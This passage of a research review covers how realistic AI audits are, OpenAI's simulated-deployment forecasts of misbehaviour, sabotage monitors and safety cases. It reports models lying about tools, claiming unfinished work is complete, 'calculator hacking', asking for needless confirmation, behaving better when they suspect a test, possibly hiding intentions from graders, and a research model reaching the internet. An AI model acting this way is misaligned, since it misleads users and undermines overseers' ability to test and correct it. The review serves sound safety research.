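The comparison transcripts are a weak point of the study because neither set is close to a fair sample of what coding agents do. One set consisted of 25 coding sessions, all by Kissane. The other had 30 transcripts, a third of them coding sessions. The rest were conversations chosen from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, because they involved harmful requests or people in unusual or vulnerable situations.

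Kissane and colleagues found that judges varied greatly in how well they detected audits, so a win rate depends on both the audit and the judge. The win rate is most informative when the judge is at least as good at spotting tests as the model the developer wants to test.

The order of the transcripts can affect the result. *Measuring eval awareness* found that judges chose the audit as the real one more often when it came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and by 7 to 9 with the more capable Opus 4.5. With a 40-point difference, a win rate of 32.8% could be the average of about 13% when the audit comes first and 53% when it comes second. Researchers can balance the order so that it doesn't favour one condition, but the average may still hide how uncertain the judge was.

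The order within each comparison cannot explain all of the main result. The average win rate under default Petri was 4.6%, so if half of the audits came second, those audits won at most about 9% of their comparisons. The other two measures, the model's remarks and its realism ratings, also improved when the auditor had real materials.

Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed, and every judge found transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. Judges comparing tests with real transcripts might therefore be reacting to the model's writing style rather than the situation. Kissane and colleagues checked for a related effect by running one of their scenarios with a different model, from DeepSeek, and found no notable change in the win rate.

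### Newer models and more realistic audits

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two more ways to improve Petri on newer models. In the first, a copy of the model under test criticises each of the auditor's planned actions and explains what would make it look more like real use. The auditor then revises the action, and the copy chooses the most convincing version. The second, DISH, runs the model inside the real software that developers use for coding agents, while Petri controls what the model receives. In the table, each model judged its own audits. The revision method was tested on 149 varied scenarios and DISH on 24 coding scenarios, half of which were rewordings of the other half.

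| Model | Win rate before revision | After revision | Coding win rate without DISH | With DISH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The improvements are proportionally large, but most of the audits are still easy to recognise. With DISH, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. The researchers also gave the auditor real materials, as Kissane and colleagues had done, and GPT-5.5's win rate stayed at 1% or less. The 32.8% figure for Sonnet 4.5 is therefore a poor guide to how well real materials would work on a newer model.

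The same model guided the revisions and judged whether they had worked, which is a circularity like the one in Lamp and colleagues' work on simulated users. Ahlqvist and colleagues did check whether the gains came only from auditors abandoning the intended test for something more ordinary. The win rate still rose in scenarios where the auditor followed its instructions about as closely as before.

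They also re-created 50 real coding tasks and compared each re-creation with the original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. Both transcripts had the same task, so the environment must still have contained clues. This is much less encouraging than Souly and colleagues' near-chance result, although the two studies used different models, auditing set-ups and real sessions.

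Unlike Kissane and colleagues, the researchers found clear changes in behaviour after revising the audits. The average score for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini, but fell for GPT-5.5. For all the models that they examined closely, the revised audits were longer and less blunt, and built up more slowly to any chance of misconduct. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in the original audits had often been a drastic reaction to intense pressure, and the revised audits mostly removed that pressure. In the revised audits, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often reported actions that it had not taken.

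These changes don't measure evaluation awareness alone, because the models also faced different situations and might have behaved differently even if they had never suspected a test. A developer also cannot correct an unrealistic audit by assuming that the true rate of misconduct is higher, since one of these models misbehaved less in the more realistic audits. Language models produced the scores, and the researchers had not checked the realism and concerning-behaviour scores against human ratings.

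Making audits more realistic also takes computing that could be used to search for more faults. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computing for longer audits with more attempts, they found more concerning behaviour than with the revision method, but the transcripts were less realistic. A developer looking for faults to fix might prefer the longer audits, while one estimating how a model will behave in production has more reason to prioritise realism.

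### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Better materials may never make tests fully match real use. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that one difference is deliberate. Testers have to limit the harm an untrusted model can do, but people who use the model have to give it some power to affect the world, which makes harm possible. A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test by working out that it could not cause serious damage there. If it behaved well only in such settings, its good test record would be little evidence of how it would behave in production.

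The premise about testing is broadly right, though some tests are safer than others. AISI's ranges with live internet access allowed agents to affect real people, so a test can include some real danger. That incident also shows why testers try to avoid such danger.

The argument is weaker when it moves from claiming that a difference exists to claiming that an agent can recognise it. An agent about to send an email may have no way of knowing whether a person will receive it, and a missing reply can reveal the test only after the email has been sent. The argument is stronger when an agent can investigate before it acts, or when the work involves something hard to fake, such as a large live system with many users. The models in Souly and colleagues' study did poorly at recognising re-created coding tasks, but they were judging finished transcripts and could not explore the environment as OpenClaw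 did.

The shift also matters much less for estimating how often an honest but careless agent deletes the wrong file than for claiming that a model has no hidden intention to do harm.

Measuring evaluation awareness has the same difficulty. Researchers cannot observe how a new model behaves in real use without first deploying it. They could build one environment that resembles a test and another that resembles production, but both would be tests, and a capable model could recognize them as tests. One reader of the post suggested a series of tests from obvious to realistic, to find the point at which a model stops noticing that it is being tested, but conceded that a model might only pretend to stop noticing. Researchers can also start from real conversations with an older model, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and simulate the tools' replies, but people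 may use the new model in ways they never used the older one.

*Deployment Awareness* argues that a model may sometimes recognise real use with confidence, so tests would not be reliable just because the model failed to recognise them.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, a follow-up to the original post by the same authors, proposes using people in place of the untrusted model. A human red team would explore two environments, one a close copy of the planned test and the other with real coding tools, a computing cluster and internet access. The researchers would also train a classifier on the team's transcripts, because language models can pick up clues in text that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier could tell the environments apart, a model of about human ability probably couldn't either.

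This avoids giving an untrusted model dangerous access, and people have no obvious reason to hide what they notice. But it is expensive, and the authors acknowledge that the classifier receives only what the people chose to investigate, whereas a model might use a faint clue in the text to decide where to look next. The comparison also holds only for models that are no better than the red team at exploring a computer system, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy suggests that such a team may already be hard to find.

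## Forecasts checked against real use: OpenAI's simulated deployments

The most direct way to check whether a testbed's results carry over to production is to use them to make a numerical forecast, then compare it with what happens after release. OpenAI did this for ordinary ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where Williams, Sheahan, Raymond and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave and then measured how often it did. Most of the misbehaviour they tracked is much milder than sabotage, but they published the size of their errors and traced their causes, which few testbed builders have been able to do.

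### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers pick users' messages at random from real conversations with an older model, delete everything after each message, and have the new model write the next reply. For example, a user may have discussed a tax form with GPT-5.2 and then asked it to check a sum. GPT-5.4 receives the conversation up to that request, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and replies to the request.

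An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. The researchers add anything important to their list of categories, then finalise the instructions for the graders, which are language models that label each reply. For each category, the forecast is the share of replies that the graders flag. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the share flagged with the forecast.

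OpenAI simulates only one reply in each conversation. A user might have responded differently to the new model's answer, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI released four models in the GPT-5 series. All came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The researchers left out conversations with business customers, those with attached files and those with people who reach the models through their own software, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

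OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden or sensitive content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished work or inventing a tool's output.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The final forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, though not made entirely before release.

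### Large changes and small ones

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, a rise from 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 replies counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100, which suits rates that differ so widely. The correlation is high partly because the same kinds of misbehaviour tend to be common in every model. For GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, compared with about 0.87 for simply assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

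Beating that assumption is harder, and overall the simulation did not. The registered test scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the actual counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

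The researchers also express each error as a multiple, max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁), where *r*₁ is the forecast and *r*₂ the real rate. A forecast of half or twice the real rate has an error of 2, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for six of the categories.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
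|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was the clearest success, coming within 5% of the actual rate, which had more than tripled. Fabricated facts hurt the simulation's average most, partly because they were the most common misbehaviour. Without that category, the simulation would have had a better average than the assumption of no change, but it would be unfair to drop a category after seeing the result. The researchers had also mistyped the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 in their registration,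 which made the assumption of no change look worse. Even with that error in its favour, the simulation did not beat the assumption by a statistically significant margin.

The simulation was more useful for categories whose rates had changed more. It came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This is expected because the old rate is already a good estimate when the new one is nearly the same, while the simulation has some consistent bias.

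OpenAI's usual tests include hard prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared how well the hard prompts and the simulation predicted whether a rate of misbehavior would rise or fall. In 13 comparable cases over three releases, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six cases the hard prompts missed concerned extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test gave no prediction.

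However, a developer learns which rates have changed a lot only after release. The results for all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, are therefore a fairer guide to how far a developer can trust a predicted rise or fall. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of these cases, and the hard prompts did so in 16.

### A forecast 21 times too low

The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In 700,000 replies, that is the difference between about 12 cases and about 246. The behaviour became about three times as common as in GPT-5.2, which had a rate of 11.0, although the forecast implied that it would almost disappear.

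Calculator hacking is also the method's main success at finding something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated audit detected it, and they conclude that the audit would have found it before release. This is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one, so it is limited evidence of what an audit can find. The researchers also looked for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations and found none. They claim this rules out anything more common than about 0.003%, but that assumes the audit detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

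So the same method detected a behaviour in one model and got its rate badly wrong in another. Most errors were far smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. But the largest errors were roughly ten times that, and a developer who sees a reassuringly low forecast can't tell whether it has one of those errors.

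### Separating the simulator from the conversations

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from production, or because people talk to the new model differently than they talked to the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 again after it was in use, this time starting from real conversations users had with it.

| Rates compared | What is the same on both sides | Source of any difference |
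|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations; GPT-5.4 in real use | Model and conversations | The environment |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations; GPT-5.4 simulated on its own | Model and environment | The older conversations |
| GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations; GPT-5.4 in real use | Model only | Both together |

The two errors multiply, so they can cancel out. If the environment halved the rate of some misbehaviour and the older conversations doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

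The environment caused larger misses than the age of the conversations did. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since corrected. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to such differences because it involves misusing a tool, and a small change in how the tool is offered or how it responds could make misuse more or less likely.

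This failure shows that a testbed can mislead its builders even when it uses authentic materials. The user messages were all real, but the forecast was wrong because part of the system that produced the replies did not work as it did in production. Someone reading the transcripts might not have noticed the problem.

The older conversations did have some effect. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week for one model than it did between successive models. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so shifts in what people asked for do not explain all of the variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

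A developer can measure the environment's error before a release by simulating the model already in use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, did this with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be noise. This check can miss a fault that affects only the new model, for example if the new model relies more heavily on a badly simulated tool.

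According to the same report, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much. A developer that keeps improving a testbed also has to keep the old version running to check the forecasts made with it.

### How often sessions looked like tests

Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The researchers showed complete sessions to GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning from those sessions for remarks about being tested for alignment and, more broadly, for any reasoning about how someone would grade or oversee it. In the table, scheming means covertly pursuing aims that the developer does not share.

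| Sessions | Classed as tests | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9% to 100% | None | 0.8% to 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional tests, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Most of the real sessions it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

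The researchers' monitors also judged that the model's reasoning about being tested or overseen affected its decisions more often in the alignment tests than in simulated deployment.

The close match between 5.12% and 5.38% is good evidence that the simulation adds few obvious clues to an ordinary chat, but weaker evidence that no model could find any. Most of the text in a simulated session is real, so a judge has only the last reply to distinguish it from a real one. GPT-5.2 also classified one session at a time, which is a less demanding check of the simulation than the realism win rate, where the judge knows that one of the two sessions is a test.

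In this experiment, GPT-5.2 also continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier answers, and it might detect that those answers do not sound like its own.

### Coding agents and live systems

A chat reply is mostly text, but an agent repairing a program may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and services that keep changing. Recreating everything the agent might touch exactly as it was can be impossible in practice, but running an unreleased model on live systems risks the harm that the test should predict, such as leaked secrets or damaged data.

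The researchers had another language model make up the result of each command, as the auditor does in Petri, but gave this simulator four aids. First, it could read the original session. If the new model repeated a command that the old one had run, the simulator could return the same result, including a brief service failure, which is worth reproducing because such failures often lead to misbehaviour. Second, it could run commands in an isolated copy of the code as it stood at the time, so results that needed no network could be genuine. Third, it had a database of commands and results from other sessions, which showed what each tool's output normally looks like. Fourth, it had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

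The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 continued work that GPT-5.4 had begun, and a judge based on GPT-5.4 read the real and simulated endings in random order. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

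Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up. The original session helps less as the new model departs from it, because it contains responses only to the commands that were given. The researchers had also alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds, so part of the success may come from instructions tuned to this judge's weaknesses.

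Later results were slightly lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one in 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for the next major model. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge both times, so the fall may reflect a better judge rather than a worse simulation. Even so, it was right less than 60% of the time. Anthropic's audits mostly did much worse on this measure, but they had to invent the whole session, while OpenAI's simulations invented only the ending.

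Whether the simulation predicts what agents do in real work matters more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its forecasts for ChatGPT as "still experimental" and reports significant biases in them. It also reports that in simulated coding work, GPT-5.5 and its predecessor each seriously misbehaved in 0.01% of cases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. Of the results in these documents, this comes closest to a successful forecast of harmful conduct by agents, although OpenAI did not publish the rates from real use.

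The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. Over 54,218 simulated coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of its sessions, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test more often, the improvement would not carry over fully to real work.

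OpenAI therefore looked only at tasks where neither model had shown such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This addresses suspicions the model wrote down, but not any it kept out of its reasoning.

The original traffic also came from several models, so the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% does not measure how much suspicion the simulation added. Astra might be equally suspicious in real work. OpenAI puts more weight on the win rate, and reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in production and simulation. Counting signs of test awareness in Astra's own real sessions would be a more direct check.

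### Public conversations and other testbeds

Outside researchers cannot normally read a company's private conversations, so the OpenAI team repeated its chat forecasts with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts from the public data were still right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

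Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The public data was least accurate in the categories a sabotage tester would need most. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five models and found errors about 37 times as large in six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. A few extreme misses probably account for that multiple, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories, including those six, was only 3.6. Larger errors in the six categories are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample had no more than two messages from the user, and some consisted of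 a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies. Published Petri scores were available for 11 of these models, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. That is surprising, because Petri puts models in invented high-stakes situations, while WildChat is full of everyday questions. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults, such as making things up, may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, the two methods could agree closely and still reveal little about rare, serious misconduct.

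Measurements may also carry over poorly between testbeds built for monitoring untrusted agents. *Simulated Control Evals* (Olmo, Zhang and Tracy, 2026) found that using one control testbed to estimate safety scores on another gave an error of 10.1 percentage points, while using a simulation of the target testbed gave an error of 3.6 points.

### Rare harms, new abilities and the graders

Sampling real use at random shows how common a behaviour is, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurred once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

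The coding simulations are smaller still. None of Astra's 54,218 sessions reached the monitor's highest severity level, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. At that rate, a company that ran a million such sessions would have about 55 cases.

The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from situations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for it afterwards. If conversations about deleting data made up 1% of real use but half of the sample, each flag among them would count as a fiftieth of a flag in the estimate. This makes better use of the computing budget, but the developer has to know which situations are dangerous.

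If a new model could run a company's servers unattended for a week, people would give it tasks and permissions that appear in none of the older conversations. The researchers warn that they tested fairly similar models, so their results do not show that the method would still work after such a jump in ability. OpenAI continues to use red teams and targeted tests alongside the method. A sabotage testbed can put a model in a rare or new situation on purpose, but it cannot show how often that situation will arise in production.

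Comparing a forecast with real use also does not test the grader, because the same grader produces both numbers. If a model concealed its intentions equally well before and after release, both counts would be too low and the forecast would still look accurate. Many of the misalignment categories depend on reading the model's reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

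OpenAI has tested its monitor for coding agents on real sessions. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, staff labelled 21 of them as seriously misaligned, and the monitor flagged these 97.6% of the time over ten attempts at each. But staff could only label sessions that someone had found, and these may be easier to detect than the ones nobody has found.

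## What a safety case may infer from a testbed

A developer can have good detection rates, red-team results and forecasts and still lack an argument that its system is safe to use. A safety case has to connect each result to a claim about production through several steps, any of which can fail.

### From a risk to a test result

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out steps for arguing that an AI model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They start with risk models, which describe how someone could use the AI model to cause serious harm. From each risk model they derive proxy tasks, which evaluators can run safely in place of the real crime. They then define the setting for each evaluation and connect its results to the claim. In their notation, large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest on evidence, so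 a critic can dispute one step without rejecting the whole argument.

The table follows one invented example through the template.

| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A criminal with little training uses the model to take over a company's network | The developer overlooks another way to cause the same harm |
| Proxy task | The model attacks a cyber range by itself | A person and the model together could do what the model cannot do alone |
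| Setting | Ten attempts with standard tools and a fixed budget | A real attacker would spend more or build better tools |
| Result | No attempt gets past the halfway point | The model failed on purpose, or the range was broken |

The argument assumes that any model able to carry out the real attack could also do the proxy task, so the proxy should be no harder than the attack. AISI's ranges without active defenders suit this argument well because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. Success on these ranges is weaker evidence that a model would succeed elsewhere.

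However, this argument works only for models that fail, and GPT-6 Astra completed Zero Energy in all eleven runs. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that the model will not misuse its ability, or that safeguards will stop it if it tries. Both arguments require a more realistic testbed. The first requires a test that the model takes for real, and the second requires realistic background activity.

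### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the protection of models during research, staff use and public release. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. In September, OpenAI had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. It described full safety cases as a goal it was still working towards.

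The table draws on a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), but the last column is inference. Alignment here means the model itself behaves as its developers intend. The classifiers are programs that detect dangerous uses so the company can block them.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | What a test should resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines | Isolation and monitoring | Those same machines |
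| Use by staff | The internet and the company's messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The company's daily work |
| Public release | Wherever customers use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Work for strangers, some of whom want to cause harm |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Its frontier models train without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually test the containment, much as the Pentagon's year-round red teams test military networks. Before staff use a model in their normal work, the company tests it for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays employees' recorded coding sessions.

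A central control can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but a safety case should not treat this as the time needed to stop harm. When a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September, the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. According to 日本時事新聞, the job kept running until staff stopped it about two and a half hours later.

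eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August OpenAI had announced a stricter rule, under which staff would halt a flagged process unless they could confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The rule may not yet have applied to the September job. Either way, a test of the stop mechanism alone would have missed the longest delay, which came after a person had started checking. The system now halts a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

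### What isolation costs in realism

A model that will search the web for its users has to practise searching. 程 (2026) points out in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* that removing all web tasks would disconnect training from the work the model does later. OpenAI therefore lets its models search and browse a cached copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*).

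A cached copy of the web can contain authentic pages, but it lacks the latest news, and strangers cannot reply to a question the model posts. Skill at finding information in the cache may transfer well to the live web. It is harder to test how a model would treat real people online. AISI's ranges with live internet access revealed such behaviour by accident.

Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, cutting live internet access from all its internal evaluations. If a model is trained and tested offline, it might learn that a live connection means its actions have real consequences. This is a conjecture, but a developer could check it by comparing the model's behavior in offline tests with its monitored behavior when staff first use it online.

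A test of the research stage can isolate the model without losing realism, because the model works on isolated machines at that stage. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company's research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, and that models in development may not have finished their safety training. A successful containment test therefore belongs in the safety case for research, but is weak evidence about the released product.

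Research can also be more demanding than ordinary use. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a test of one agent would not show whether the containment could hold that many. The isolation is also incomplete, because the company needs some outside connections to run and watch its experiments. A safety case for research would have to list those connections and show that they are secure.

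### Approving a testbed for one stated use

Armed forces have long used simulations in place of live tests that would be too dangerous or expensive. The US Department of Defense requires a simulation to go through three steps. Verification checks that it does what its designers specified. Validation checks how well it represents the real world, if possible by comparing it with data from live tests. Accreditation is an official's approval of the simulation for a specific purpose. A simulator approved for teaching pilots a route needs separate approval before it can be used to predict how many aircraft would survive the flight.

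The F-35 fighter shows how difficult this can be. Outdoor ranges could not reproduce dense modern air defences, so pilots flew some of the aircraft's final test missions in a simulator. Those missions finished in September 2023, years later than planned, partly because the simulator took so long to build and validate. Testers can use live flights to check whether the simulated aircraft flies correctly, but they cannot stage a full battle to check the rest of the simulation.

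Sabotage testbeds have the same gap. A company could reasonably accredit one for measuring false alarms, which it can check on production work, but not for measuring the share of sabotage caught, unless it had a representative set of real sabotage. OpenAI's forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour were checked against live data, and one was 21 times too low.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that, for each claim, developers name the sandbox, the assumptions, how they measured the result and which scenarios they ran. The result supports a claim about deployment only as far as the assumptions justify it. The paper groups these assumptions under six headings, which the table applies to a sabotage test.

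| Heading | Question for a sabotage test |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Do the files, tools and colleagues behave as they would in production? |
| Coverage | Which kinds of work and sabotage did the test include? |
| Observability | What could the agent do without leaving a record? |
| Containment | How much harm could the agent do during the test? |
| Transfer | Why should the result hold in production? |
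| Governance | Who reviews the evidence, and which decision does it inform? |

Singh and colleagues also define fifteen measures of evidence and hold that a claim can be no stronger than the weakest measure it needs. For example, if a claim depends on how quickly staff respond to an alarm, very realistic files cannot make up for an unrealistic response time. This is a sensible rule for a safety case, because one bad step can ruin the argument. But someone has to decide which measures a claim needs, and a developer could leave out one that would weaken its case.

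Accreditation makes a named official responsible for such decisions, but that official can still be wrong. Singh and his co-authors warn against treating a supervised process as technical validation. They also distinguish repeatability from transfer, because a testbed can consistently give the same wrong result.

### When real work sets off more alarms

In this invented example, a monitor flags 90% of sabotage and 1% of honest sessions in a testbed. The company expects 100,000 honest sessions a month and has enough reviewers to read 1,000 alarms. The example also includes ten sessions with sabotage. The table shows the effect of the false alarm rate rising to 5% in real work, which could happen if the testbed's background activity was too clean.

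| | Testbed rate holds | Real work raises more alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Sabotage sessions flagged | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Alarms that reviewers read | 1,000 of 1,009 | 1,000 of 5,009 |
| Share of all sabotage reviewed | 89% | 18% |

The last row assumes that reviewers choose alarms at random. In the second case they read about a fifth of the alarms, so they see about 18% of the sabotage, a fifth of the 90% that the monitor flags. The monitor recognises sabotage as well as before, but reviewers don't read most of the sabotage it flags. Even a rise in the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.8% would reduce the share of alarms reviewed to about half.

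Reviewers would find more sabotage by starting with the most suspicious sessions than by choosing at random, provided the monitor ranks sabotage near the top. If it ranks unusual but honest work higher than sabotage, they could find less. A safety case that relies on human review therefore needs evidence that the monitor ranks sabotage near the top and that reviewers recognise sabotage when they read it.

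The company could hire more reviewers, or raise the alarm threshold and accept that the monitor will catch less. Under a rule like the one eWeek describes, too many alarms would also interrupt research, because staff would have to halt any process whose alarm they could not dismiss in time.

### No failures in 3,000 runs

In a second invented example, a developer gives an agent a chance to sabotage its work in each of 3,000 runs, and it never does. If its true rate of sabotage were 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore put a 95% upper bound on the rate at about 1 in 1,000. When a large number of runs contain no sabotage, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs.

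The bound assumes that the developer would have noticed every failure. If the graders recognise only half of all sabotage, the upper bound doubles to about 1 in 500.

The result applies only to situations like those in the test. Suppose 1% of production sessions involve a kind of task that the test never included, and the agent sabotages half of those sessions. It then sabotages at least 1 in 200 sessions overall, five times the supposed upper bound. The developer could run the same test another 30,000 times without finding the problem. More runs also won't help if the agent behaves well whenever it recognises the test.

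### Many environments or one close copy

The number of environments matters as well as the number of runs. If all 3,000 runs take place in one perfect copy of an office, the developer learns about only that office. Suppose instead that the developer does 300 runs in each of ten offices, picked at random from those where the agent will work, and again sees no sabotage. The same calculation, with offices in place of runs, gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of offices where the agent sabotages its work often enough for 300 runs to reveal it. With 50 runs in each of 60 offices, the bound falls to about 5%, although fewer runs per office make it easier to miss a rare failure.

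This is a reason to build many adequate environments rather than one near-perfect copy. Robotics researchers similarly vary a simulation's physical properties so that their results depend less on any one setting. The variation covers only the features somebody chose to vary, so sixty offices with the same simulated staff would not show how the agent behaves around different colleagues.

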